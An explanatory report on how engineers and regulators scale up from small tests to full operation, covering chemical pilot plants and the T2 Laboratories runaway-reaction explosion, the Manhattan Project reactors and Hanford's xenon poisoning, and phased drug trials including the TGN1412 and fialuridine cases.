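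Cleaver, however, says there is no fixed rule. For a 10,000-litre tank, he suggests going from about 1 litre in the laboratory to a pilot of 500 to 1,000 litres. The first step is a factor of at least 500, and only the second is close to ten. Taking the largest jump at the pilot stage makes economic sense if a failed pilot is cheap, because the company has the least to lose there, but it makes less sense if the failure could kill someone.

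### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that blended solvents, scaled up from one litre to full production in a single step. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had never worked with reactive chemical processes when a distributor asked them in 1998 to make MCMT, an additive that raises the octane rating of petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) gives the fullest account of the runaway reaction that followed.

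The chemist worked out a three-step process from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor in 2000 and 2001. T2 then built a plant around a used 2,450-gallon reactor, which holds about 9,300 litres. In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with an organic liquid in a solvent called diglyme, giving off heat and hydrogen. The glass reactor never needed cooling and occasionally needed heating, but the large one had only about one twenty-first as much surface per litre.

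The first full-size batch, in January 2004, produced unexpected heat in the first step, so T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction in Batch 5 ran out of control, and Batch 10 also became hotter than expected. The company changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it never repeated one to isolate the cause. After Batch 11, the chemical engineer wrote to investors that the plant had started up successfully. At Batch 42, in July 2005, T2 increased the batch size by a third, and the Board found no record of further analysis.

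On December 19, 2007, during Batch 175, the temperature kept rising past the point where the operator would normally have started the cooling water. At 1:23 p.m. he had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds (635 kilograms) of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including the chemical engineer, and injured 32, of whom 28 worked at nearby businesses. Pieces of the reactor landed up to a mile away.

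Investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, although they couldn't establish which part had failed. A single stuck valve or blocked pipe could have stopped the cooling. T2 did no preventive maintenance on the system, and the operator had no backup water supply immediately available. The reactor had a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release excess pressure, but T2 had sized it for the hydrogen a normal batch produced. The disk was set to open at 400 pounds per square inch, and the Board calculated that the same disk set at 75 would probably have prevented the explosion.

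The intended reaction released dangerous heat, and above about 199°C the sodium also reacts with the diglyme, much more violently. T2 normally ran the first step at about 177°C, and the chemist reported that his laboratory tests never exceeded 193°C, about 6°C below the point where the second reaction starts.

A test at an intermediate size might not have prevented this. A 100-litre reactor would have had 4.6 times less surface per litre than the glass one, so it would probably have needed cooling. That would have revealed the heat problem with about a hundredth of the chemicals used in a full-size batch. But T2 had the same warning from three of its first ten full-size batches and kept going without a hold point. An ordinary pilot run would also have missed the second reaction unless the cooling failed.

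The Board found the second reaction in test cells that held 116 millilitres, about a ninth of the volume of T2's glass reactor. The apparatus minimises heat loss through the cell walls, so the mixture heats up much as it would in a large vessel. In sealed cells with T2's normal recipe, the temperature rose by as much as 1,300°C per minute and the cells burst. T2 could have learned about the danger from a smaller test than the ones it ran, if that test had retained heat the way the large reactor did. One of T2's design consultants had called for a formal hazard study, which the Board thought would probably have led to such testing. The Board found no evidence that T2 did the study.

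Two earlier accidents show that an intermediate test isn't enough by itself. MFG Chemical, in Georgia, made three batches in a 30-gallon reactor before its first batch in a 4,000-gallon one in 2004. The large batch used a different recipe, and the company hadn't realized how much less cooling each gallon would get. The reaction ran away and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. Concept Sciences, in Pennsylvania, built a 10-gallon pilot plant to make hydroxylamine, which can explode at high concentrations. Its first full-size batch exploded in 1999 and killed five people. In both cases the Board found that the company hadn't properly studied the hazards of the reaction.

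Small increases in batch size also need checking. In 2006, Synthron, in North Carolina, received an order for slightly more of a paint additive than its normal recipe would make. Managers added all the extra ingredient at the start, which more than doubled the rate at which the reactor produced heat. The resulting explosion killed one worker and destroyed the plant.

### Alternatives to enlarging the whole plant

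The Board's test cells are an example of scaling down, in which engineers make a small test resemble the large plant, even if the small test then performs worse. Cleaver recommends detuning small equipment in this way. For example, a company worried about mixing can stir its one-litre tank slowly enough to match the 30-second mixing time of the 10,000-litre tank and see whether the yield falls.

Engineers can also test the most uncertain part at full size and leave out the rest. Some reactors consist of thousands of identical tubes, so testing a single tube of the final length and width shows how the reaction will behave in all of them. Rocket engineers have similarly scaled up by fitting more injectors of nearly the same design into a larger chamber. Testing one tube or injector can't show whether the fluid will divide evenly among thousands of them, so engineers need a larger test or a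 calculation to check that.

Engineers need a mathematical model for the parts they don't test at full size, and they need measurements to build it. Riekert points out that they must use the model twice, first to work out reaction rates from the behaviour of the laboratory reactor and then to predict the behaviour of the large reactor from those rates. An error in how the model separates the chemistry from heat transfer can therefore affect both calculations. He concludes that computation can't resolve Damköhler's dilemma.

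Finally, a company can avoid scaling up by building many copies of a small unit, which engineers call numbering up. Each copy has a scale factor of 1, so a test of the first one is a full-size test. The copies also get cheaper with experience. Weber and Snowden-Swan, in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise*, report that costs fall by about 10 percent with each doubling of experience for plants built on site, and by about 20 percent in a survey of more than 40 chemical processes that also counted operating experience. They estimated the cost of a unit that turns sewage sludge or manure into 10 barrels of oil a day:

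| | Capital cost per barrel of daily capacity |
|---|---|
| First unit | $166,300 |
| 1,500th unit, costs falling 10% per doubling | $54,740 |
| 1,500th unit, costs falling 20% per doubling | $15,800 |

Testing the first unit would cost about $1.7 million, but a single large plant would probably be cheaper per barrel of daily capacity. Under the usual rule that cost grows with capacity to the power of 0.6, one plant with the capacity of all 1,500 units would cost about $134 million, or $9,000 per barrel. This comparison is very rough because it applies the rule over a huge range of sizes, but it suggests that even the 1,500th unit would cost more per barrel than the large plant. Numbering up therefore makes most sense when a central plant has other disadvantages, such as the expense of transporting sludge and manure from the roughly 15,000 municipal wastewater plants and 40,000 dairy farms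 in the United States.

Copying a unit also copies its faults. If corrosion takes three years to appear and the company installs all 1,500 units within two years, it will have to repair every one. The company still needs to pause after installing the first few units, long enough for slow problems to appear.

### Smaller pilots and AI-assisted models

Companies are now trying to get the same information from smaller pilots. Chemical Processing describes the "minimum viable pilot plant", an idea borrowed from software start-ups. Each such pilot tests a specific hypothesis instead of demonstrating the whole process. Many of these pilots are modular, so a factory can build them in sections while workers prepare the site. Benz says this can take months off a project.

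IPA is wary of methods from the software industry, where a company can release a product and fix the bugs later. In IPA's database, every attempt to do this with a commercial process plant led to extremely expensive repairs, abandonment or accidents. IPA's position is still compatible with using the method for pilots, as long as companies don't use it for the final plant. IPA also lists four features that call for more extensive piloting, up to a fully integrated pilot plant: many linked steps, several new steps, a recycle stream and a solid feed. Testing one uncertain reactor on its own would be a poor choice for a process with most of these features.

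Chemical Processing reports that companies are using machine learning alongside digital twins to learn faster from each experiment and improve decisions. The benefit is hard to judge because the article gives no figures for time saved or failures prevented. Such models also depend on the range of their data. A model fitted to T2's 110 laboratory batches would have had no measurements above 193°C, and so no sign of the reaction that began at 199°C. An AI system that searched the literature might have done better, since the Board found a hint of that reaction in a 1960 patent. Someone would still have had to heat a small sealed sample to find out how violent the reaction was.

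## What did the reactors before Hanford verify, and what did they miss?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went from the first nuclear chain reaction to industrial plutonium production in about two years. In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three new neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. Some of the others turn uranium into plutonium, which the project wanted for bombs. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is 1 and grows if k is above 1.

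The early reactors were stacks of uranium and graphite, so engineers called them "piles". The graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium.

| Pile | First ran | Power | Graphite | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1) | December 2, 1942 | 0.5 watts, briefly 200 | 385 tons | None |
| X-10, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | November 4, 1943 | 1 megawatt, later about 3.6 | 675 tons | Air |
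| B Reactor, Hanford, Washington | September 1944 | 250 megawatts (design) | 1,200 tons | Water |

A reactor can't be tested first at the scale of a chemist's flask, because a small pile loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain a reaction. CP-1 was therefore already large. Hanford's B Reactor had only three times as much graphite but over a million times the power. Most of the scale-up was in neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. Power rose by a factor of 5,000 from CP-1 to X-10 and 250 from X-10 to the B Reactor, far above the factor of ten that many chemical engineers use.

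### The piles that came before a chain reaction

*Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) reports that about 90 piles were built in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, some 60 of them in the United States. Many were too small to sustain a reaction, and some contained no uranium because physicists only wanted to test the graphite. In an exponential pile, physicists put a neutron source at the base and measured how quickly the neutron count fell with height. From this they could calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same materials, which let them compare designs using only a fraction of the uranium that a self-sustaining pile would need.

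Small tests can also lead people to reject a good design. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. Reed calls this an experimental error, and it led the German programme to rely on heavy water, which was hard to obtain. Germany built about 20 piles but never achieved a self-sustaining reaction, partly because of the bad measurement and partly because of funding cuts.

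Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago checked CP-1 as they built it up in layers. Before a pile is critical, meaning able to sustain a chain reaction, each neutron from a steady source leads to k more, then k², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k). The count is 10 times the source at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99, so its inverse falls to zero as k approaches 1. The team plotted a version of this inverse after successive layers and extended the line to zero, so they could predict which layer would make the pile critical. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the pile shut down in the meantime.

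The finished pile had 57 layers, about one more than it needed, according to Argonne National Laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* explains that Fermi had planned a sphere, but the pile became critical sooner than expected and ended up with a flattened top. The team had used measurements to correct the plan before risking a chain reaction.

CP-1 showed that natural uranium and graphite could sustain a controllable chain reaction. It also gave a higher k than anyone had expected. This widened the choice of designs to include water-cooled reactors, which had looked doubtful because water absorbs neutrons. But CP-1 had no cooling or radiation shield and stood in the middle of a city, so it provided little guidance on running a reactor at high power for months.

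### X-10 was only partly a pilot for Hanford

X-10 took over that job. DuPont, the chemical company that designed and built both X-10 and Hanford, originally planned to cool Hanford's reactors with helium. An air-cooled reactor would be quick to build and similar enough for the designers to learn from. But in February 1943 DuPont switched Hanford to water, mainly because helium compressors and a leak-proof shell looked too difficult, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Reactor Design and X-10*. X-10 stayed air-cooled because the bomb designers at Los Alamos, New Mexico, urgently needed its plutonium.

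X-10 therefore couldn't test Hanford's most important new step. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The ORNL Graphite Reactor* calls this the one way X-10 fell short of its original purposes. Engineers partly made up for it by fitting a few Hanford-type water-cooled tubes into X-10's experiment holes. This let them study a single tube, but not the behaviour of a whole water-cooled reactor.

Snell and Weinberg point out in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge Graphite Reactor* that X-10 showed a reactor could run continuously and safely at full power and temperature. It also exposed a manufacturing problem. The uranium came in short cylinders called slugs, which had to be sealed in airtight aluminium cans, and the sealing proved "devilishly tricky". To find leaks, workers weighed each slug before and after ten days of heating, since a leaking slug would oxidise and gain weight. A full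 load took about 43,000 slugs. Hanford also needed canned slugs, and Snell and Weinberg thought the canning problem had nearly ruined that project.

More than 390 of Hanford's staff trained at Oak Ridge, according to *A diamond in Dogpatch* (Greene, 2018). Engineers also used the reactor there to irradiate samples of Hanford's graphite, concrete, metals and sealants, as well as a 25-square-foot section of its steel and Masonite shield.

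X-10's most valuable result was evidence that the planned plutonium bomb would fail. Based on studies of tiny samples made in cyclotrons, Los Alamos had planned a gun-type bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè tested the first plutonium from X-10 and found that it contained more plutonium-240 than the cyclotron samples. This isotope, which forms when plutonium absorbs an extra neutron, splits spontaneously so often that the gun design couldn't work. Los Alamos had to switch to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Hanford's plutonium didn't arrive until February 2, 1945, so without X-10 the laboratory would probably have discovered the problem about ten months later.

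### Enlarging plutonium separation a billion times

An irradiated slug is mostly uranium, with some intensely radioactive waste and a tiny amount of plutonium. Chemists first worked out how to extract the plutonium using micrograms of it, so the full-size plant would be about a billion times larger than the experiment, according to *Seaborg and Plutonium Chemistry*. They dissolved the metal and added bismuth phosphate, which formed a solid that carried more than 98 percent of the plutonium out of solution.

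The separation process had to be scaled up about a billion-fold, but much of it was chemistry in well-mixed liquids, which usually scales well. The switch to water cooling didn't affect it, so the separation plant at Oak Ridge was a true pilot. It used remotely controlled precipitators and centrifuges behind thick concrete. By March 1944 it was shipping plutonium by the gram, which covered a million-fold increase and left about a thousand-fold increase still to make. Between February and July 1944, its operators raised the share of plutonium they recovered from 40 to 90 percent.

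Greene credits these improvements with most of the reduction in Hanford's separation plants from a planned eight to three, and considers this perhaps the pilot's greatest effect on Hanford, but the timing casts some doubt on this. According to *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, DuPont's September 1943 agreement with the government already covered only two separation plants, along with three reactors. The Oak Ridge plant hadn't processed any slugs by then. The pilot may have confirmed that a few plants would be enough, but it can't explain the whole reduction.

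That agreement also shows how much the steps overlapped. In late 1942 the project's leaders decided not to wait for results from Oak Ridge before designing Hanford, and construction was under way before X-10 first ran, with no hold point between the two. The project risked wasted work to save time, as a company does when it starts engineering its plant while the pilot is still running, but it went further by starting construction too.

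### The B Reactor shuts itself down

Fermi loaded the first slug into the B Reactor on September 13, 1944. Early on September 27, the reactor ran for about three hours at a higher power than any earlier reactor, according to *Pile Operation*. Then the power began to fall, and by September 28 the reactor had shut down completely. It had reached only about 9 megawatts, less than 4 percent of its design power. Some hours later it could run again, but then it lost power and shut down as before.

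John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, suspected a fission product, one of the fragments left when uranium splits. The timing suggested that one fragment was decaying into another, which absorbed neutrons and then decayed with a half-life of around 12 hours. Three pairs of fragments seemed to fit. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that the staff split into three teams to calculate how each pair would behave. The matching pair was iodine-135 and the xenon-135 it decays into.

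A nucleus's cross-section, measured in barns, describes how readily it absorbs neutrons. The largest cross-section known at the time was about 50,000 barns. Wheeler had calculated that a fission product would cause trouble if its cross-section exceeded about 150,000 barns. Babcock put xenon-135's at about 3.5 million barns.

### Why the poisoning grows with power

Xenon forms in proportion to the rate of fission, and so to the flux, φ. It disappears in two ways. It decays at a rate λ, with a half-life of 9.14 hours, and it turns into harmless xenon-136 when it captures a neutron, at a rate σφ, where σ is its cross-section. Once formation and removal balance, the amount of xenon is proportional to φ/(λ + σφ). Multiplying by σφ gives the number of neutrons it captures each second, and dividing by the fission rate gives the loss relative to the reactor's supply of neutrons:

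poisoning = maximum × σφ ÷ (λ + σφ)

At low flux, most xenon decays before capturing a neutron, so doubling the flux almost doubles the poisoning. The poisoning levels off near its maximum once the flux is high enough that almost every xenon nucleus captures a neutron.

*Determining Reactor Flux from Xenon-136 and Cesium-135 in Spent Fuel* (2012) gives a cross-section of 2.6 million barns, which is lower than Babcock's figure. With that value, the poisoning reaches half its maximum at a flux of about 8 × 10¹². *Experiment Facilities of the Oak Ridge Graphite Reactor* reports that Sheppard measured X-10's highest flux as about 1.1 × 10¹².

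| Place | Flux | Share of maximum poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of X-10 at 500 kilowatts (scaled down) | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 2% |
| Centre of X-10 at about 3,600 kilowatts | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12% |
| Usual upper limit in later power reactors | 5 × 10¹³ | 86% |

The limit in the last row comes from *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, a training text.

For Hanford, Erkman (1953), in *Xenon Poisoning Calculations Based on Tube Power*, uses the power of each fuel tube in place of the flux. If every tube produces the same power, p megawatts, his formula gives a loss in k of

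3.13% × p ÷ (p + 0.194).

At 250 megawatts, each of the B Reactor's 2,004 tubes produced about 0.125 megawatts on average. The loss to xenon was therefore 39 percent of the maximum, or 1.2 percent of k, and somewhat more if some tubes ran hotter than others. Xenon alone could use up the water-cooled design's margin, which Crawford Greenewalt, who led DuPont's technical work, had worried in early 1943 was only about one percent in k.

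### Why nobody noticed at Oak Ridge

Snell and Weinberg argue that xenon poisoning was detectable at X-10 despite the reactor's low power. They estimate that at 500 kilowatts, xenon reduced X-10's k by about a fortieth of a percent, roughly one-fiftieth of the loss at Hanford, and that operators would have had to pull a control rod out 15 inches over 20 hours to compensate. Lyle Borst and others at Oak Ridge saw the effect clearly once they knew what to look for. Some accounts blame X-10's low power for the earlier failure to notice xenon. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, writes that the poison had not been observable at earlier power levels.

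Warming had hidden this loss. X-10 also lost some k as its temperature rose, so operators routinely pulled the rods out after starting it and had no reason to treat a slow further drift as unusual. Larcamp's advice to predict a pilot's results before running it might have helped, because someone who had calculated how far the rods should move to offset the warming could have asked why they moved further. By the summer of 1944, X-10 was running at seven or more times its earlier power, which would have raised the hidden loss to about a fifth of a percent, but nobody noticed it.

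Glenn Seaborg and others had raised the possibility of poisoning as early as 1942. In early 1944, physicists used X-10 to measure how strongly samarium and gadolinium absorbed neutrons, but those measurements couldn't reveal anything about xenon. Wheeler and Babcock visited Oak Ridge to look for signs of a poison in the reactor's behaviour, but the operators hadn't calibrated their instruments well enough to measure k as the reactor started and stopped. Babcock thought he had the authority to insist on better measurements, but decided not to because he needed to stay on good terms with the Oak Ridge staff. More than 40 years later, he still didn't know whether that had been the right decision.

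X-10 therefore gave a false pass on xenon that could have been avoided. The pilot produced a measurable warning, but its operators were not set up to detect it.

### The extra tubes

The original water-cooled design had 1,500 fuel tubes, but the B Reactor had 2,004. When xenon shut it down, the operators loaded uranium into more of them, which provided the higher k the reactor needed. The Department of Energy attributes the recovery to raising the power enough to overwhelm the xenon, but by the formula more power means more poisoning. According to Bankoff, the power levelled out with around 1,950 tubes loaded. Operators discharged the first irradiated slugs on Christmas Day, 1944.

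The participants gave different accounts of who had asked for the tubes and why:

- Babcock said that he and Wheeler had pressed for them. Wheeler was worried about fission products, but Babcock's case to DuPont's manufacturing managers rested on many small losses, such as slightly thicker tubes and extra holes for instruments. George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, probably took the decision to approach the managers.
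- Bankoff, who also worked on the project, credited Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design effort. In his account, Worthington added a margin of one-third because this was normal practice in chemical engineering.
- Alvin Weinberg, who had worked on the original design, replied that the figure of 1,500 came from a limit of 200 tons of uranium in the spring of 1942. More uranium later became available. In Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, he passed on one colleague's report that Fermi had first suggested 2,004 tubes, and Wheeler's report that Graves had made the decision.

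An earlier source, *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952), supports part of Babcock's account. It states that the designers provided spare k in case a fission product with a large cross-section appeared, although they didn't know which one. The accounts may all be partly true, since several people could have wanted more tubes for different reasons. According to *Xenon Poisoning*, some scientists objected at the time that DuPont was being too cautious.

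It's also unclear how badly the reactor would have performed without them. Bankoff thought it might have been inoperable if the poison had outpaced the fuel. Babcock expected it to run at perhaps 100 to 200 megawatts. The formula supports Babcock's estimate, because a reactor with any spare k can run at some lower power, where it makes less xenon. If the whole one-percent margin had been available to offset xenon, 1,500 tubes could have produced about 140 megawatts. Hanford would still have made plutonium, but at little more than half the planned rate.

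Babcock remembered the extra tubes as raising k by only about a tenth of a percent, but they also lowered the flux by spreading the same power over more uranium. At 250 megawatts, Erkman's formula gives a loss of 1.4 percent with 1,500 tubes and 1.2 percent with 2,004, so the lower flux may have helped more than the increase in k.

This safety margin worked against an unforeseen problem because everything that absorbs neutrons reduces the same quantity, k, so a reserve of k covers an unknown absorber as well as a known one. Babcock compared it to "putting money in the bank". Safety margins usually do little against unforeseen problems. Spare tubes, for example, would not have helped if a slug had swelled and jammed or if the aluminium had corroded.

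Adding the margin also caused little delay, provided DuPont did it early enough. The tubes passed through heavy shield blocks, which the manufacturer had to drill before shipping. The blocks were almost ready to leave when Babcock made his case, and drilling the extra holes delayed them by about a week. By his account, construction crews could not have made the change once the blocks had reached Hanford.

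## How do phased clinical trials limit risk and cost, and what do they catch?

DuPont began building Hanford before its pilot reactor had run, and mainly risked money and time. A company that similarly rushed a new drug would risk the health of thousands of people, so governments require it to test the drug on small groups first. The US rule, 21 CFR 312.21, divides this testing into three phases, which generally run in sequence but may overlap (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*). Phase 4 is the usual name for monitoring after approval, according to the clinical research company Quanticate.

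| Phase | Main question | Typical size | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the drug do in the body, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | 20 to 80 people | $3–11 million |
| 2 | Does it work against a particular disease, and what are its short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | Up to about $40 million |
| 3 | Do its benefits outweigh its risks? | Several hundred to several thousand patients | $40–400 million |
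| 4 | What happens in ordinary use? | Everyone who takes it | Varies |

The costs are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they apply one trial's cost per patient to every phase. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* estimates that adding a drug to a large trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, costs $21.2 million for 160 patients, or $132,500 each. A short study in healthy volunteers would normally cost less per person. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of $671 million and 10.8 years for all three phases, including the cost of failed drugs and tied-up capital. As with a pilot plant, most of the saving comes from stopping bad candidates before the expensive last step.

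### Raising the dose

Phase 1 is also divided into smaller steps. A few people receive a low dose, and researchers give the next group a higher dose only if the first group stays well.

Cancer researchers often follow a rule called "3+3". Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one patient has a severe side effect, three more try the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has a severe side effect. If two or more of the first three have severe side effects, the researchers stop raising the dose.

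If a dose causes severe side effects in half of all patients, there is a 12.5 percent chance that none of the first three patients has them, and a 4.7 percent chance that exactly one does and the next three don't. The researchers would therefore raise the dose about 17 percent of the time. They would raise it 49 percent of the time if the dose harmed 30 percent of patients, and 91 percent of the time if it harmed 10 percent. The rule usually stops very toxic doses after testing few patients, but it can't measure a moderate risk accurately.

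Escalation also depends on a safe starting dose. Researchers traditionally took the highest dose that had caused no harm in animals, known as the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), and started people on a small fraction of it. This method failed badly in a 2006 trial in London.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody from the German company TeGenero, intended to treat autoimmune diseases and a type of blood cancer. T cells, which direct much of the immune response, normally need two signals to activate, one through their main receptor and one through a second receptor called CD28. TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. TeGenero hoped it would multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

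Monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The first human dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times lower.

The research company Parexel planned to test TGN1412 on 32 healthy volunteers in groups of eight, with six in each group receiving the drug and two a placebo. The application for ethical approval said that this number was "not based on a formal statistical assessment". According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first infusion began at 8:00 a.m. on March 13, 2006, and the sixth at 9:00. Symptoms appeared one to two hours after infusion, and by midnight all six men who had received the drug needed intensive care. Their T cells had released a flood of cytokines, the chemicals immune cells use to signal each other, and several of their organs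 were failing, but all six men survived.

By these timings, the first man could have shown symptoms at about 9:00 at the earliest, as the sixth infusion began. According to Attarwala, he was already ill by then and the staff went ahead anyway. In either case, waiting two hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five. Even a full day between volunteers would have added only about a week for each group of eight, or about four weeks over the whole trial.

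Before the trial, an immunologist told the ethics committee, in a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be completely excluded. Neither the committee nor the medical assessor at the UK regulator questioned the short intervals between volunteers.

### Why the animals and the cell tests missed it

A 500-fold margin only helps if people respond to the drug in roughly the same way as monkeys. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of how researchers calculate human doses, attributes the failure to a difference between monkeys and humans in how CD28 is distributed on effector memory T cells, which react quickly to infections the body has had before. As a result, humans had a different kind of response. TeGenero had told regulators that the relevant part of CD28 was identical in monkeys and humans, but Attarwala cites a later review that found differences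 of up to 4 percent.

The Royal Statistical Society suspected an earlier mistake. The most important claim about TGN1412 was that it would act mainly on regulatory T cells. Most T cells carry the drug's target, CD28, so there was no obvious reason to expect this. The evidence came from rodents, in which researchers had used a related antibody because TGN1412 binds poorly to rodent CD28.

The monkeys' cytokine levels had also risen moderately after treatment, although the animals did not become ill. As with the xenon at X-10, the small test produced a measurable warning sign that nobody followed up.

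Earlier tests on human blood cells had also suggested that TGN1412 was safe, but the antibody in those tests was not fixed to a surface. In *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, researchers fixed it to a surface before adding human white blood cells, and the cells released large amounts of cytokines. This experiment resembles the sealed-cell tests in which investigators found T2's second reaction. Both were smaller and cheaper than the tests that had missed the problem, but they were done only after the accidents.

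### New rules for the first human dose

The British government asked a panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. The panel made 22 recommendations, according to Day (2006) in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. For new drugs of this kind, it advised giving the first dose to only one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. Researchers now call this sentinel dosing. The Royal Statistical Society added that trial plans should justify the interval between volunteers, the starting dose and the size of each increase.

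Sentinel dosing works best for detecting reactions that are fast and affect nearly everyone. If a drug harmed one person in ten, there would be only a 10 percent chance of seeing the harm in the first volunteer. A one-day wait would also miss any harm that took a month to appear.

*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* recounts that the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it after another first-in-human trial killed a volunteer in Rennes, France, in 2016. For high-risk biological drugs, the agency wants companies to base the first dose on the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people. Researchers estimate it mainly from human cells. Trials then start near the bottom of the range in which the drug works, even if animals tolerate higher doses. Attarwala lists MABEL among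 the methods used to set TGN1412's dose, but in the same article's summary of lessons blames the use of a fraction of the no-adverse-effect level.

*Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* describes how researchers set the starting dose of a cancer drug that directs T cells against tumours. In a test on cells, they found the concentration that produced 10 percent of the maximum killing effect. They calculated that an infusion of 4.9 nanograms per kilogram would briefly produce the same concentration in a patient's blood. Applying a tenfold safety factor to the animal results gave 3.2 nanograms per kilogram. They chose 3 nanograms per kilogram, just below the lower figure.

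A very low first dose means more steps before the drug can help anyone, and patients in the first groups may get no benefit. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a 2026 review, still recommends MABEL as the main basis for choosing the first dose of immune-stimulating drugs, because their effects can rise steeply with dose. It suggests using computer models of the immune system to avoid starting too low.

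### Harms that take months to appear

A trial validates a drug only for the length of treatment it tested. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, had caused no toxic reactions in animals at a hundred times the human dose, according to Attarwala. A pilot study then treated 43 patients for two or four weeks, and an initial examination of the results showed no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of a phase 2 trial in 1993, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped treatment for everyone, but seven patients became severely ill after that. Five died, and the other two survived only with liver transplants.

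The drug had been damaging mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the animal results to a transporter found only in human mitochondria. But woodchucks with hepatitis B later developed mitochondrial injury too, after looking healthy for the first eight weeks of treatment. The injury appeared after about 12 weeks, so longer animal tests might have revealed the danger. Four weeks was too short in either species, just as a one-week pilot run is too short to show an impurity that takes six weeks to build up.

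### Stopping a weak drug after ten patients

Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, and researchers can treat many patients with an ineffective drug before they find out. In 1989 Richard Simon, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, published a way to reduce that number by splitting the trial into two stages.

Suppose researchers consider a cancer drug useless if it shrinks tumours in 10 percent of patients and worth pursuing if it does so in 30 percent. They first treat 10 patients. If at most one responds, they stop. Otherwise they treat 19 more, and the drug passes if at least six of the 29 respond.

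A useless drug has a 0.9¹⁰ chance of producing no responses in the first 10 patients, or 35 percent. Its chance of producing exactly one is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. The researchers therefore drop it early about 74 percent of the time, and it uses 10 + 0.26 × 19, or about 15, patients on average. The same calculation for a useful drug gives:

| | Useless drug (10% respond) | Useful drug (30% respond) |
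|---|---|---|
| Dropped after 10 patients | 74% | 15% |
| Patients used, on average | 15 | 26 |
| Passes the whole trial | 4.7% | 81% |

A trial with no early stop would need 25 patients to do about as well. Simon's design uses on average 10 fewer when the drug is useless and about one more when it is useful. It also drops 15 percent of useful drugs after only 10 patients, which matters more if the company has few other candidates.

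In theory, this is a very good test. If only one drug in ten were useful, 66 percent of the drugs that passed would be useful. Real drugs do worse in phase 3 than this suggests, partly because the calculation counts any drug that shrinks tumours as useful.

### How many drugs pass each phase

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* repeats undated figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of the remainder pass phase 3. At these rates, out of 100 drugs entering phase 1, 70 would reach phase 2, 23 would reach phase 3, and six or seven would pass it.

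The last figure looks low. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that about 10 percent of drugs entering phase 1 win approval. If 23 out of 100 reach phase 3 and 10 are approved, at least 43 percent must pass phase 3. The review of cancer drug discovery gives historical pass rates of 40 to 65 percent for phase 1 and about 40 percent for phase 2. At those rates, at least 38 to 62 percent would have to pass phase 3. Cancer drugs do worse than average, with less than a 5 percent chance of passing all three phases.

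Even at the top of this range, more than a third of the drugs that pass phase 2 fail in phase 3. These false passes are expensive. In 2026 del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, missed its goal in a late-stage trial. Novartis's chief executive had predicted annual sales of up to $5 billion for the drug, and the company lost $30 billion in market value after the trial failed, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026).

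Such failures happen partly because phase 2 trials are small. If a drug barely passes Simon's test, with six responses in 29 patients, its observed response rate is 21 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 40 percent. Drugs also reach phase 3 because their early results were good, and some of those results were due to chance.

Phase 2 trials also often measure a substitute for the outcome patients care about, because that outcome takes too long to observe. A tumour can shrink without the patient living longer, for example if the cancer soon becomes resistant or the side effects are severe. A larger phase 2 trial would measure the shrinkage more precisely but still wouldn't show whether patients live longer.

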